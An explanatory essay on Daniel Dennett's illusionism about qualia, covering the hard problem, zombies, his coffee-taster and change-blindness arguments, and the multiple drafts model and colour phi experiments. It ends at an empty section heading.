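# Dennett's illusionism, the self as a model made by the brain, and the problem of qualia

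## What the dispute about qualia is about

Qualia (singular "quale") are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of coffee to the person drinking it. Philosophers have long argued over how such qualities could arise from a brain. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) argued that qualia do not exist, and that what needs explaining is why people are so sure they do. This position is now called illusionism. Its opponents reply that it denies the existence of what a theory of consciousness ought to explain.

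### The taste of coffee

When someone sips coffee, receptors in her mouth and nose react to its chemicals, and her brain tells it apart from tea and from yesterday's weaker pot. She will recognise the same blend next week. She may remark that it is bitter and reach for the sugar. All of this concerns the causes and effects of a brain state, which philosophers call the state's function. But the coffee also tastes a certain way to her, and it is natural to think of the taste as something beyond that function.

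Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, illustrated this with an imaginary computer that replaces a winery's human tasters. Someone pours a sample into a funnel, and the machine later types out a chemical assay with a comment: "a flamboyant and velvety Pinot, though lacking in stamina". It might beat the human tasters on every test of accuracy and consistency that the winemakers could devise. Many people will still feel certain that the machine does not enjoy the wine, or taste anything at all. Dennett wrote that anyone who shares that certainty believes in qualia in the sense he meant to demolish.

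In that sense qualia have four features. They are ineffable, because nobody can tell another person exactly how the coffee tastes, however eloquent the speaker. They are intrinsic, which means that an experience has them in itself, regardless of what it does or how it relates to other things. Being round is a standard example of an intrinsic property, whereas being an uncle depends on having a niece or nephew. If the taste of coffee is intrinsic to the experience, it could stay the same while everything the drinker was disposed to do, say or remember about it changed. Qualia are also private, since the wine machine might pass any test from outside too. Finally, the person who has them knows them directly, simply by having the experience.

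Recent authors mostly prefer the term "phenomenal property", meaning a property of an experience that makes it feel a certain way. Using this term does not commit them to Dennett's four features. To be phenomenally conscious is to have experiences with phenomenal properties, and a realist about feelings thinks that such properties exist. People come to believe in them through introspection, the capacity to attend to one's own mental states and form judgments about them. One of the main points at issue is how far to trust introspection.

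Physicalism is the view that everything is physical or made up of physical things. Something can be physical in this sense even if physics textbooks don't mention it. Digestion, for example, consists entirely of physical processes, and physicalists expect the same to be true of minds.

Researchers have not agreed on what the word "consciousness" means. According to the philosopher Tim Bayne's *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?* (2026), some disciplines use it for sentience and others for awareness. Still others use it interchangeably with "experience" or "qualia". Bayne explains the phenomenal sense with examples such as feeling sand between the toes or tasting a ripe strawberry, and contrasts them with dreamless sleep, which feels like nothing. He also cites a 1988 paper in which Kathleen Wilkes argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had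 no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Bayne notes that this settles nothing by itself, since those languages had no word for quarks either. Still, the lack of a synonym makes it harder to assume that everyone who has thought about minds has needed the concept.

### The hard problem and the zombie

*Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), is the best-known statement of why feelings are puzzling. Chalmers began with what he called the easy problems, such as how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, gains access to its own states and reports on them. They are easy only in a relative sense, and Chalmers allowed a century or two for working out the details, but it is clear what a solution would look like. Each problem concerns a function, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it.

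The hard problem is to explain why brain processes come with felt experience at all. Chalmers held that this question stays open even after science has explained every function associated with experience, and he contrasted it with a question about genes. Once a biologist has shown how DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, anyone who complains that the biologist has not explained how DNA is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene", because a gene is just something that stores and passes on that information. But someone who hears a complete account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours can still ask why any of it feels like something, apparently without misunderstanding any of the words.

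Chalmers takes it as obvious that the hard problem makes sense and remains unsolved. Dennett thought it a chimera, according to *A very special user illusion*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore's obituary of him (2024). He proposed to replace it with what he called the hard question, which asks what some content goes on to cause or alter once it has entered consciousness. An answer to the hard question would consist entirely of functions, and the two men disagreed about whether such an answer could ever be complete.

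Zombies illustrate the same disagreement. A philosopher's zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. It drinks coffee, complains that it is bitter and may even talk about the mystery of taste, but it does not feel like anything to be the zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern discussion to the 1970s, when Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours exactly but who felt no pain and saw no colours, and Robert Kirk argued that such beings are possible.

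The zombie argument requires only that zombies be possible, though nobody in the debate thinks they exist. If physicalism is true, the physical facts about a creature determine all the facts about it, including what it feels. If a zombie is possible, the physical facts don't determine what a creature feels, so physicalism is false. A physicalist can reply that nobody really conceives of a zombie, or that the idea is coherent but zombies could not exist.

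The zombie thought experiment also raises a problem for believers in qualia. A zombie would insist, as sincerely as anyone, that its coffee has a taste no science could capture, because the same physical causes would produce its speech. Since the zombie would be wrong, an illusionist asks how we can be so sure that we are right.

### Three ways to treat an anomaly

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, the paper that gave illusionism its name, Keith Frankish (2016) illustrates the choices with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. If a performer appears to have this power, one might accept that it is real and revise physics to include psychic forces. One might accept that it is real but explain it by a known force, such as electromagnetism. Or one might conclude that the performer has no such power and look for the trick.

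Frankish calls it radical realism to accept that feelings are real and change the science to accommodate them. Chalmers is a radical realist in this sense, since he thinks that explaining experience takes a new, nonreductive kind of theory. So are dualists, who hold that phenomenal properties are not physical, and "mysterians", who think the problem is beyond human understanding. Frankish also counts Galen Strawson as a radical realist, for the view that phenomenal properties are intrinsic to the basic entities of physics. Radical realists take feelings to be just as strange as they seem. They then have to explain how such feelings could affect what people do, if physical causes already suffice for every movement of the body.

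Conservative realists, who include most physicalists, accept that feelings are real and expect ordinary science to account for them. Some, including Brian Loar, Christopher Hill and David Papineau, hold that feelings are physical states and seem otherwise only because of the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences from the inside. Conservative realists often concede that introspection misrepresents feelings in some ways, for example by making them seem ineffable. Frankish calls this concession "weak illusionism" and reserves plain "illusionism" for the stronger claim that no experience has phenomenal properties.

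Illusionism in the strong sense denies that experiences have phenomenal properties. Besides Dennett, Frankish lists Nicholas Humphrey, Derk Pereboom, Georges Rey and James Tartaglia among its defenders. He also points out that U. T. Place, an early defender of the view that mental states are brain states, had already called phenomenal properties "mythological" in 1956. Because illusionists deny that there are any such properties, they can agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties would not fit into physical science, and with the conservatives that the science should stay as it is. But they face what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain, without relying on real feelings, why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties.

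The comparison with psychokinesis favours illusionism, because few readers believe in psychokinesis, and those who do rely on what they have seen or heard of other people's performances. A realist will say that the evidence for the taste of coffee is of a completely different kind.

### How philosophers divide

The best figures come from Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, which reports a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers around the world. Just under a quarter of those invited completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,020 respondents answered a question about theories of consciousness, and the table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could endorse more than one view or give some other answer.

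| View | What it holds, roughly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | To be in a conscious state is to be in a state with the right function | 33.0% |
| Dualism | Consciousness is something non-physical | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | Conscious states are brain states | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | Consciousness is a basic feature found throughout nature | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism | There is no such thing as consciousness, at least in the phenomenal sense | 4.5% |

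Illusionism was not on the list. The closest option was eliminativism, at 4.5%, but that figure may well undercount Dennett's allies. Dennett himself resisted the word "eliminativist", and someone who agreed with him could reasonably have chosen functionalism.

The answers on the hard problem suggest more sympathy for part of his case. In the PhilPapers results, 62.4% thought there is a hard problem of consciousness and 29.8% thought there is not. People who reject the hard problem outnumber eliminativists by more than six to one, so most of them must think they can reject it without denying that consciousness exists. On the mind in general, 51.9% favoured physicalism and 32.1% opposed it. Unless the people who answered these two questions differed a good deal, a fair number of philosophers must accept both physicalism and the hard problem. Opinion was more divided on zombies, which 36.5%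 found conceivable but impossible, 24.4% possible, and 16.4% inconceivable.

### Dennett's work and what he denied

Dennett moved to Harvard as an undergraduate to argue with the philosopher W. V. Quine, took his doctorate at Oxford under Gilbert Ryle, and spent most of his career at Tufts University. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he argued directly against the concept of qualia, using fifteen imaginary and real cases, including one about two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy the coffee they taste. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he argued that the brain runs many processes side by side, with no central place where their results come together before an inner observer. He compared consciousness to the "user illusion" of a computer's desktop.

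Dennett's *Sweet Dreams* (2005) used findings such as change blindness, people's failure to notice large changes in a scene, to cast doubt on familiar convictions about qualia. A 2015 paper, *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, took up the idea that the brain works by prediction. In 2016 he adopted Frankish's label, illusionism, and called the view the obvious default theory of consciousness. *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) placed his account within a history of biological and cultural evolution. He published a memoir in 2023 and died on 19 April 2024, aged 82.

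Throughout this time other writers described Dennett as denying that anyone is conscious. Chalmers cited the 1991 book as an example of a theorist choosing to "deny the phenomenon". Blackmore recalls that the charge annoyed Dennett. She answers it with a passage from the same book, in which he describes sitting in a rocking chair one spring morning, listening to Vivaldi and watching the sunlight on a maple tree. He found the experience delightful and asked how it could be something physical happening in his brain. According to Blackmore, he never doubted such experiences, only theorists' claims about them.

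Dennett's own wording in 1988 supports her. He granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, and that whenever someone experiences a thing as being one way rather than another, some property of something happening in that person makes this so. But he denied that any such property is special in the ways qualia are meant to be. He conceded that one could still call these properties "qualia", just as a biologist could apply *élan vital*, the old term for a life force, to DNA. He thought this would be foolish, and that it was better "tactically" to declare that there are no qualia.

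Dennett's denial of qualia is only partly a decision about vocabulary. He was just as suspicious of milder terms, and listed "phenomenal properties" among the expressions he wanted people to feel uncomfortable using. Even if a critic drops the claims that qualia are ineffable and private, and says only that experiences have a felt character, Dennett does not accept it. Frankish separates two meanings of "conscious experience". If the phrase means experiences with phenomenal properties, illusionists deny that there are any. If it means the states that philosophers describe in that way, whatever those states turn out to be like, illusionists accept that the states exist but reject the description.

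## Dennett's arguments against qualia

*Quining Qualia* takes its title from a joke dictionary of philosophers' names, in which "to quine" means to deny resolutely that something real or important exists. In the paper, Dennett used what he called "intuition pumps", short stories that bring out what people assume about their own experience and then make them doubt those assumptions. He did not offer a proof because a proof needs well-defined terms, and he thought the everyday idea of a quale was too muddled to provide them.

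Dennett accepted the everyday way of talking about how things taste. For example, we say that orange juice tastes sweeter before we eat pancakes and maple syrup than after, and that a swallow or two of coffee brings the old taste back. He thought people go wrong when they suppose that they could remove everything about how the juice stimulates the drinker and how she reacts, and still have the taste left over.

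The four features describe this leftover, which is intrinsic because it remains once you set the drinker's reactions aside. Being intrinsic is supposed to make it simple, and a simple quality has no parts to list for someone who has never had the experience. This is one reason it is ineffable. Because it is also private and known directly, the drinker is the only possible authority on how the juice tastes to her. Most of Dennett's stories attack that authority.

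### Chase and Sanborn

Mr Chase and Mr Sanborn taste coffee for Maxwell House. With half a dozen colleagues, they make sure its flavour stays the same from year to year. After six years, Chase confesses that he no longer enjoys the work. When he arrived, he thought Maxwell House was the best coffee in the world. He says it tastes just the same to him today, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste.

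Sanborn has stopped liking the coffee too, but he gives a different reason. He says that his standards haven't changed and he would still love the old taste, but the coffee no longer tastes that way to him. Since the other tasters all agree that the flavour is the same, he concludes that something has gone wrong with his taste buds or some other part of his perceptual machinery.

Each man could be right about himself. But the taste may have changed too slowly for Chase to notice while his standards stayed the same, which is the condition Sanborn describes. Sanborn could be making the opposite mistake if his standards have changed and he misremembers how the coffee used to taste. Similarly, people who go back to their old classroom are often surprised at how small the desks are, because their sense of what counts as large has grown with them and their memories haven't adjusted. Or both taste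 and standards may have changed a little in either man.

To choose between these possibilities, Chase has to compare today's sip with one he took six years ago, which he has only as a memory. He will judge that the taste hasn't changed if it has stayed the same and his memory is accurate, but also if the taste and his memory have drifted together. Concentrating harder on today's coffee won't help him tell which has happened. He does know that he used to like Maxwell House and now doesn't, and Sanborn knows the same about himself.

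In 1988, Dennett knew of nobody who still claimed that people are infallible about their own qualia, and he thought that defending the claim would require giving up too much. One way to defend it is to claim so little that nothing could count against you, like the man in Wittgenstein who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it. Another is to let the judgment create the fact, so that the coffee tastes the same to Chase because he judges that it does. Dostoevsky can't be mistaken about the colour of Raskolnikov's hair because he made Raskolnikov up, but defenders of qualia want them to be more real than the details of a fictional character.

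Other people could test Chase's story better than he can, up to a point. They could give him blind tastings. If he fails to recognise a coffee he tried a few minutes ago, there is little reason to trust his claim about a taste from six years ago. If he does well, and knows a good deal about what connoisseurs look for, his story gains support. A physiologist who found a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue would likewise have evidence for Sanborn's story. Dennett compares Chase to someone who feels feverish and has a hunch about his temperature that a thermometer could prove wrong.

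But these tests may not settle the question either. What Chase says and does depends on both the taste he gets and how he reacts to it, and a test measures only the combined result. It would probably detect a large change in one, but might miss small changes in both. Dennett makes the problem harder by imagining surgery that reroutes Chase's taste nerves, so that sugar tastes salty and salt tastes sour. Chase gradually adapts until he behaves on every test as he did before the operation. Suppose physiologists trace his recovery to a change in how his brain uses its memories of earlier tastes. Perhaps sugar still tastes salty to him, and he no longer notices because his memories have changed to match. Or perhaps his brain uses those memories before the taste arises, and the change has restored the old taste of sugar. The physiologists could know every step between tongue and speech without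 knowing at which step to place the quale. Chase can't tell them, since he would say the same thing in either case.

So where outside tests can settle whether a taste has changed, Chase has no special access to his own qualia and knows them only as he knows the temperature of a room. Where they can't, a defender of qualia has to say that there is a fact about Chase's experience that neither he nor anyone else could discover. That isn't absurd, but it fits poorly with the claim that he knows his qualia more intimately than anything else.

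### A sudden change of colour

The six years might explain all this, since a sudden change should be easier to notice. Philosophers had already imagined such a change. They worried that nobody could find out whether two people see the same colours, so they hoped to avoid the problem by comparing one person's experiences before and after a change. In their example, you wake up one morning and the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. Nobody else notices a difference, and you later learn that an evil neurosurgeon has tampered with your brain. It seems you would then know that your colour qualia had changed.

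Dennett points out that the surgeon could have done this in at least two ways. She could have reversed the signals in an early channel such as the optic nerve, which would reverse everything later in the process. Or she could have reversed only the memory links you unconsciously use to compare today's colours with yesterday's. Only the operation on the early channel would invert your qualia. But you would get the same shock on waking after either operation, and you couldn't tell from your experience which one you had had.

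### Acquired tastes

Chase assumes that he can separate how the coffee tastes from whether he likes it. His wife thinks this is silly: "Once you add the dislike you change the experience!" If she is right, Chase regains some authority about his own experience, because he certainly knows that he no longer likes the coffee. But then the taste depends partly on his reaction to it, so it is not intrinsic.

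An experienced beer drinker would agree with Chase's wife. He says that if beer still tasted the way it did at the first sip, he would never have kept drinking it, and that if the first sip had tasted the way beer tastes to him now, he would have loved it at once. If so, beer is not an acquired taste, since nobody comes to like the taste of the first sip. Dennett also imagines a pill that is supposed to make him like cauliflower, which he loathes, without changing its taste. After taking it he enjoys cauliflower, but he can't say whether the pill has changed the taste or only his attitude.

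The central question in Dennett's case is whether Chase's phrase "that taste" includes his dislike of it. Chase has never needed to decide. If readers find that they hadn't decided either, then the everyday idea of how something tastes is too vague to support a theory of qualia.

Defenders of intrinsic qualities have possible replies, though. Years of drinking may alter the taste of beer, and the new taste may then cause the pleasure. Taste and liking would change together, but the taste could still be intrinsic. The philosopher T. L. S. Sprigge went further, proposing that a quality might have its own inherent nature and also be necessarily connected with certain dispositions to behave. In *Living on the Edge*, a reply to seven essays on *Consciousness Explained*, including Sprigge's, Dennett (1993) answered that everyone else in the debate treats those two claims as contradictory. He thought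 that if escaping his objections took a revolution in metaphysics, they must be serious. Sprigge's proposal does require such a revolution, but that does not refute it. The beer example gives good reason to think that people have no settled view on whether enjoyment is part of a taste, but it does not establish that it is.

Real brain injuries raise similar questions. Dennett cites a patient who saw normal colours to the right of centre and only shades of grey to the left, and who was well aware of it. Another patient could not name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name, but he matched and sorted colours without error and had no idea that anything was wrong. If being able to sort colours is what counts, the second patient has kept his colour qualia. But then the first may have kept his too, despite saying he saw grey, because nobody tested whether he could sort colours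 on his left. When Dennett tried such cases on other philosophers, some had firm opinions that contradicted one another, and others realised that they didn't know what to say.

### The torn Jello box

Dennett denies that qualia exist, but he accepts that experience has properties that are ineffable in practice, which is why it seems to have qualities that words can't capture. He illustrates this with a trick best known from the case of the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Someone tears a Jello box in two and gives the halves to two people who will need to identify each other. When they meet, they check that the pieces fit. The torn edge is so irregular that it would be virtually impossible to forge, and no usable description captures its shape. The shape is an ordinary public property of a piece of cardboard, but about all anyone can say about it is that it fits the other piece.

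Dennett thinks that a person's senses work like one half of the box. A bird book describes the osprey's cry as a series of short, sharp, cheeping whistles, which rules out many birds but still leaves a wide range of possible sounds. When a birdwatcher hears an osprey, her hearing responds to a complicated pattern. From then on she can think of it as "that sound", but the pattern carries too much information for her to say what it consists of. Her response is private only in the sense that other people's hearing may differ from hers, and ordinary tests could reveal the differences.

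What people can describe also changes with practice. When a guitarist plucks the open low E string, the note may seem to be a single, indescribably guitar-like sound. Plucking the string again while touching it lightly at the octave fret produces a purer note an octave higher. When the guitarist then plucks the open string once more, a listener can hear the higher note within the original sound. The string produces the same mixture of tones as before, but a quality that seemed simple now has parts. This is a good reason not to infer that a quality has no structure just because nobody can describe it. But the example doesn't explain why hearing the note feels like anything, so someone who believes in qualia could accept Dennett's whole account of ineffability.

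### Change blindness

The psychologist Stephen Palmer conceded that someone could fail to notice even a huge change in her experience if it happened slowly enough, but said he was concerned only with changes that are "swift and enormous". Dennett replied in *Sweet Dreams* (2005) that people miss swift and enormous changes too.

His evidence came from an experiment that Rensink, O'Regan and Clark published in 1997. They alternated two nearly identical photographs, showing each for 250 milliseconds with a blank screen for 290 milliseconds in between, until the viewer spotted the difference and pressed a button. This often took twenty or thirty seconds. In a pair that Dennett liked to show to philosophers, one door of a kitchen cabinet switches between white and brown. The door changes colour about twice a second, so if a viewer takes twenty seconds to notice, it has already changed more than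 thirty times in front of her. Once people notice the change, they find it hard to believe that they missed it. According to the Oxford University Press textbook *Sensation & Perception*, people can also miss large features of a scene vanishing or changing colour without a flicker, if the change is gradual. Chase might have missed a change in his coffee in the same way.

Dennett then asked his audience whether their colour qualia for the door had been changing before they noticed the change. Their retinal cells had certainly been responding differently to the white and the brown.

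If a viewer says her qualia were changing before she noticed, she has to accept that they can change dramatically, dozens of times, without her knowing. She can then no longer claim to know them directly, and a scientist might be a better judge of whether they are changing.

If she says no, she keeps her authority about her own qualia, because on this view they change only when she notices a change. But then they depend on her noticing, so they are not intrinsic. She also can no longer use the zombie as an example of a creature without qualia. A zombie would miss the change for as long as she did and then notice it, so if noticing determines whether her qualia change, it is unclear why the same would not be true of the zombie.

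She might say instead that she doesn't know, perhaps because she has realised that she was never sure what she meant by "qualia". If she is sure what she meant, she has again given up direct knowledge of her qualia. If she adds that science can't find out either, she has made them unknowable to everyone, including herself. Dennett reports that all three answers have supporters, who are typically surprised that anyone supports the other two.

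Frankish (2025) argues in *Consciousness is not what it seems* that the answer "no" reverses cause and effect. People who believe in qualia think that we notice colours because of our colour qualia, but a quale that changes only after we have noticed the new colour can't be what made us notice it. Frankish also describes looking for the pickles in the fridge, failing to see them, turning away, and then finding the jar in plain view. It is odd that we missed the jar if the first look produced a quale of it, and if that look produced a blank instead, the blank should have stood out.

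Someone who answers "yes" may give up less than Dennett suggests. To notice that the door has changed, a viewer has to compare colours across a gap of almost a third of a second. She might be aware of white and then of brown, but fail to compare them. She would then have no special authority over whether her qualia had changed, but she could still know each colour directly while it lasted. Dennett could reply by asking what colour the door looked at a given moment. A viewer who wasn't attending to the door might well have no answer, but pressing the button does not test whether she has one.

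Other researchers have warned against inferring too much from change blindness. Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, in *Beyond the Grand Illusion* (2000), take it as evidence against the theory that vision builds a detailed internal model of the scene. They deny that it supports the much stronger thesis that the visual world is an illusion, and they name Dennett among those who think it does. Simons and Rensink (2005) aimed to correct common misconceptions about what such experiments show. But Dennett's question about qualia requires only the finding that people overlook large changes, which these critics accept.

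### Must a fact be checkable?

Many critics suspect that Dennett relies on verificationism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningless, or states no fact, unless someone could in principle check it. Few philosophers now accept that doctrine in general. These critics argue that there is a fact about whether Chase's coffee tastes the way it did six years ago, even if nobody can find out.

Much of Dennett's argument survives this objection. To show that Chase doesn't know directly whether his qualia have changed, Dennett needs only the possibility that Chase is wrong and can't tell. He doesn't need to deny that there is a fact for Chase to be wrong about. Dennett also accepts that there are some facts no one can know. Either some of the gold in his teeth once belonged to Julius Caesar or none of it did, and he doubts that scientists will ever be able to tell which. He allows that facts about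 qualia might be like that, but then even the person who has the qualia could not know those facts.

He also thinks that evidence can sometimes settle what introspection leaves open. In masked priming experiments, a word flashes up very briefly before a blank or patterned rectangle, and people sincerely report that they never saw the word, yet it influences what they do next. Those shown "scared" are more likely to complete "fri" as "fright", and those shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid". They may have been conscious of the word and then been made to forget it, or they may never have been conscious of it. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, says that the subjects can't tell which. But a well-supported theory of which discriminations require consciousness could favour one answer, and the subjects would then learn it from the theory. Michael Cohen and Dennett made a similar point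 in a reply on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, under the post *Cohen and Dennett on Reportability* (2012), where they wrote that they do not treat a subject's words as "the ultimate criterion or touchstone of consciousness".

Elsewhere Dennett does deny that there is anything to find out. In another of the essays he answered in 1993, William Seager argued that Dennett's verificationism was either so strong that it had implausible results or too weak to threaten qualia. Dennett replied with a story about three horses that gallop round a track. Each leads for a while, and then they all slow to a walk and go back to the stable. None of them won, because there was no finish line, and you don't have to be a verificationist to say so. Dennett claims that, similarly, each event in the brain has a time and a place, but no line separates the events that prepare an experience from the experience itself.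 It therefore makes no sense, on his view, to ask whether the brain revised some content before or after it became conscious.

The example of the horses shows that one can reject a question without being a verificationist. But defenders of qualia think there *is* a finish line, at the point where the felt quality appears. Dennett disagrees because he sees no stage at which the brain converts information into a special conscious medium. His reply to Seager therefore depends on his theory of the brain, and the stories about coffee and beer aren't enough without it.

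Seager also noticed that, on Dennett's view, nobody could tell whether they were having conscious experience or had none and were continuously forming false memories of it. Dennett agreed and said the apparent difference comes from bad concepts. Many readers will take this as a refutation of his view. Charles Siewert called the underlying attitude "third-person absolutism", meaning roughly that nothing counts as knowledge of experience unless it can be checked against evidence that others could share. Dennett disliked the name but accepted the description, and said that scientists take the same attitude to everything else they study. His opponents can accept this attitude towards everything else and still think experience is an exception.

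### What remains of the taste

Chase's poor memory of an old taste doesn't show that there was no taste, or that he doesn't know how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett had often heard people say that, despite his arguments, they still know how it is with them right now. He asks what follows from this knowledge, and what the point of claiming it is if it doesn't help Chase decide whether his taste or his standards have changed. This is one of his weaker replies. Someone with a headache seems to know something about how she feels, even if she can't say whether it is the same kind of headache she had last year.

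Many defenders of qualia never claimed that qualia have all four features. Sydney Shoemaker, for example, defined qualia as the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make sense experiences alike or different in quality. Dennett replies that this definition depends on what "phenomenal" means. Two of his visual experiences may be alike in their physiology, but Shoemaker doesn't count that likeness because people can't detect it by introspection. The two experiences may also both make Dennett think about going to bed, which he can detect by introspection. Dennett suspects that anyone who tries to explain why this isn't a phenomenal property will end up back at private, ineffable qualities that people know directly. Shoemaker later wrote that he would rather not choose between his own functional account of similarity and the standard conception of qualia, but would reject the standard conception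 if he had to. Other physicalists also try to keep feelings while giving up the four features, and Dennett's suspicion doesn't show that they can't succeed.

The arguments defeat the combined claim that a taste is independent of every reaction to it and that the person who has it can always tell, just by having it, whether it has changed. They also give good reason to think that the ordinary idea of a taste is vague about whether it includes liking or disliking. They do not prove that coffee has no felt taste while someone is drinking it. To conclude that there are no qualia at all, Dennett adds a rule that the concept is "guilty until proven innocent", which puts the burden of proof on its defenders. Someone who thinks nothing is more obvious than the taste of her coffee will want to put that burden on Dennett.

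## How the brain could make it seem that there are qualia

Whoever has the burden of proof, Dennett still had to explain why people are so sure their coffee has a felt taste. His explanation, which he worked on for more than three decades, starts with the claim that no part of the brain serves as an audience for the rest.

### No inner audience

René Descartes thought the senses sent signals to an immaterial mind through the pineal gland. He chose it because it sits on the brain's midline, whereas other parts of the brain come in pairs. Few scientists now believe in an immaterial mind. But in 1992 Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argued that many scientists still imagine a place in the brain where everything a person sees and hears comes together and becomes conscious. Dennett called this place the Cartesian Theatre.

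One reason to give up the theatre is that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests such a meeting place. Another is that the theatre would need an observer to do the seeing and understanding, and we would then have to explain how the observer does this, which is what we had hoped to explain about the person. We could divide the observer's work among simpler mechanisms, but they would repeat work that other parts of the brain had already done.

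The theatre seems plausible because we can treat a whole person as a single point and ask when each signal reaches her. Someone watching distant fireworks sees a burst before she hears it because the light reaches her first. Inside her brain, though, separate pathways process colour, shape and motion at different speeds, so one signal may arrive before another in one region and after it in a different region. We could tell from this which she experienced first only if arrival at one particular region determined the order of experience, and Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that no region has that role.

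Dennett and Kinsbourne called their alternative the multiple drafts model. Many processes in the brain interpret sensory input in parallel, revising the results over hundreds of milliseconds. Once some part of the brain has detected that a thing is green, no other part has to detect it again "in consciousness". Some results fade without lasting effect, while others affect what the person later says or remembers. What she reports depends partly on when someone asks her. Dennett and Kinsbourne compared this to an author who e-mails successive drafts to colleagues. If most of the readers who matter have read an early draft, it is arbitrary which draft counts as published.

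### The spot that changes colour

Their main evidence came from an illusion called the phi phenomenon. When two lights flash in quick succession a short distance apart, people see one light moving. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the two lights had different colours. The motion might disappear, or the light might seem to pass gradually through the colours in between.

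Kolers and Michael von Grünau published the answer in 1976. They flashed a red spot and then a green one. According to *The Logic of Appearance* (Feyaerts and Vanheule, 2017), each flash lasted about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 milliseconds, so the green spot came on about 200 milliseconds after the red. People reported a single spot that moved from the red position and abruptly turned green about halfway across. Kolers had them mark with a pointer where the colour had changed. Blue and yellow spots gave the same result (Chong, Hong and Shim, 2014, *Color updating on the apparent motion path*). The effect may not be equally clear to everyone. In his online demonstration, *Colour Phi Phenomenon*, the vision scientist Michael Bach writes that people who see the motion "may" also see the colour change, and that he is quite uncertain what he sees himself.

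The spot seems to turn green midway along its path, before the green light has come on. The brain has no information that green is coming, so it must produce the apparent change after it has registered the green spot.

Touch gives a similar result. In an experiment by Geldard and Sherrick, a machine tapped people five times on the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. The taps felt like a small animal hopping up the arm in equal steps, leaving the wrist at the second tap. When the machine stopped after the five wrist taps, people felt all five at the wrist.

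Anyone who believes in the theatre can explain the coloured spots in two ways. Dennett and Kinsbourne called the first Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials. The brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, makes up the motion in between, and presents the false sequence to consciousness. They called the second Orwellian, after the ministry in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that rewrites old records. Here the viewer is conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one. A fraction of a second later, a false memory of a moving spot replaces both experiences.

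A simple test of reaction times may not decide between the Orwellian and Stalinesque accounts. On the Stalinesque account, the brain delays the experience of red by at least 200 milliseconds. Suppose we ask people to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne expected that people would press just as quickly whether or not a green spot followed, and too quickly to leave room for the delay. That result would seem to favour the Orwellian account, but a Stalinesque theorist can reply that the brain started the button press unconsciously, before the viewer experienced anything.

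The viewer can't settle it either, because she would sincerely say the same thing in both cases. The two theorists could even agree about when and where in the brain each detection and revision happened, and disagree only about whether the revision came before or after the moment of consciousness. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that this difference is merely verbal, because they rejected the theatre and saw nothing else that could make one theorist right and the other wrong.

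This conclusion depends on the case against the theatre, and some current theories of consciousness might supply the kind of line that Dennett and Kinsbourne rejected. According to the global workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. If that happens at a definite moment, researchers could in principle find out whether the still red spot was ever made available in this way. Dennett (2015), in *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, denied that the workspace is a theatre. He thought that no threshold in it fixes when a content enters consciousness, and that a content counts as conscious only in retrospect. But whether the brain has such a threshold is an empirical question, and experiments could count against him. He had also softened his position before then. In 1992, he and Kinsbourne said that both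 accounts could accommodate any data they could imagine, but by 2003 he allowed that a good theory might let people find out whether they had been conscious of a masked word.

### Concluding without filling in

Dennett and Kinsbourne also denied that the brain has to create the missing stretch of motion. It can conclude that a red spot moved across and turned green, and use that conclusion to guide speech and memory. They used the Battle of New Orleans to explain how a brain event can represent something earlier than itself. British troops fought the battle in January 1815, fifteen days after diplomats in Belgium had signed a peace treaty. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagined a British commander in Calcutta who hears about the battle on day 35 and about the treaty on day 40. Because the letters carry dates, he can work out that the treaty came first without re-enacting the two events in the right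 order.

The 2015 paper describes the same process in terms of prediction. The brain expects things to move continuously. When it has registered red on the left and green on the right, it infers what probably happened between them, and nothing contradicts the inference. *Retrospective Inference as a Form of Bounded Rationality* (2020) similarly proposes that new information revises the brain's estimates of the very recent past, within a limited window. This helps explain why people report a moving spot, but both Stalinesque and Orwellian theorists could accept it, so it doesn't help decide between their accounts.

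Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, object that some brain activity must match what the person perceives, however it comes about. They built 100,000 random networks of 200 simple artificial neurons and trained them to output the position and colour of a single spot. The training never included a spot jumping from one side to the other and changing colour. But when a blue spot on the right quickly followed a red spot on the left, the output of 1.87% of the networks briefly indicated a blue spot in the middle before indicating one on the right. Keuninckx and Cleeremans suggest that information about colour had passed through the network faster than information about position.

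Dennett could accept that something in the brain must match the percept, because the conclusion that the spot moved is itself a state of the brain. The networks raise the different possibility that ordinary processing delays produce the odd order and the brain never rewrites anything. They don't show that human brains work this way, since Keuninckx and Cleeremans did not compare them with human results. They also aren't evidence for a Cartesian Theatre. The researchers liken the stage that collects each network's activity into a report to such a theatre, but they added that stage themselves, and they say we can learn nothing about conscious perception from the networks.

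### No second conversion

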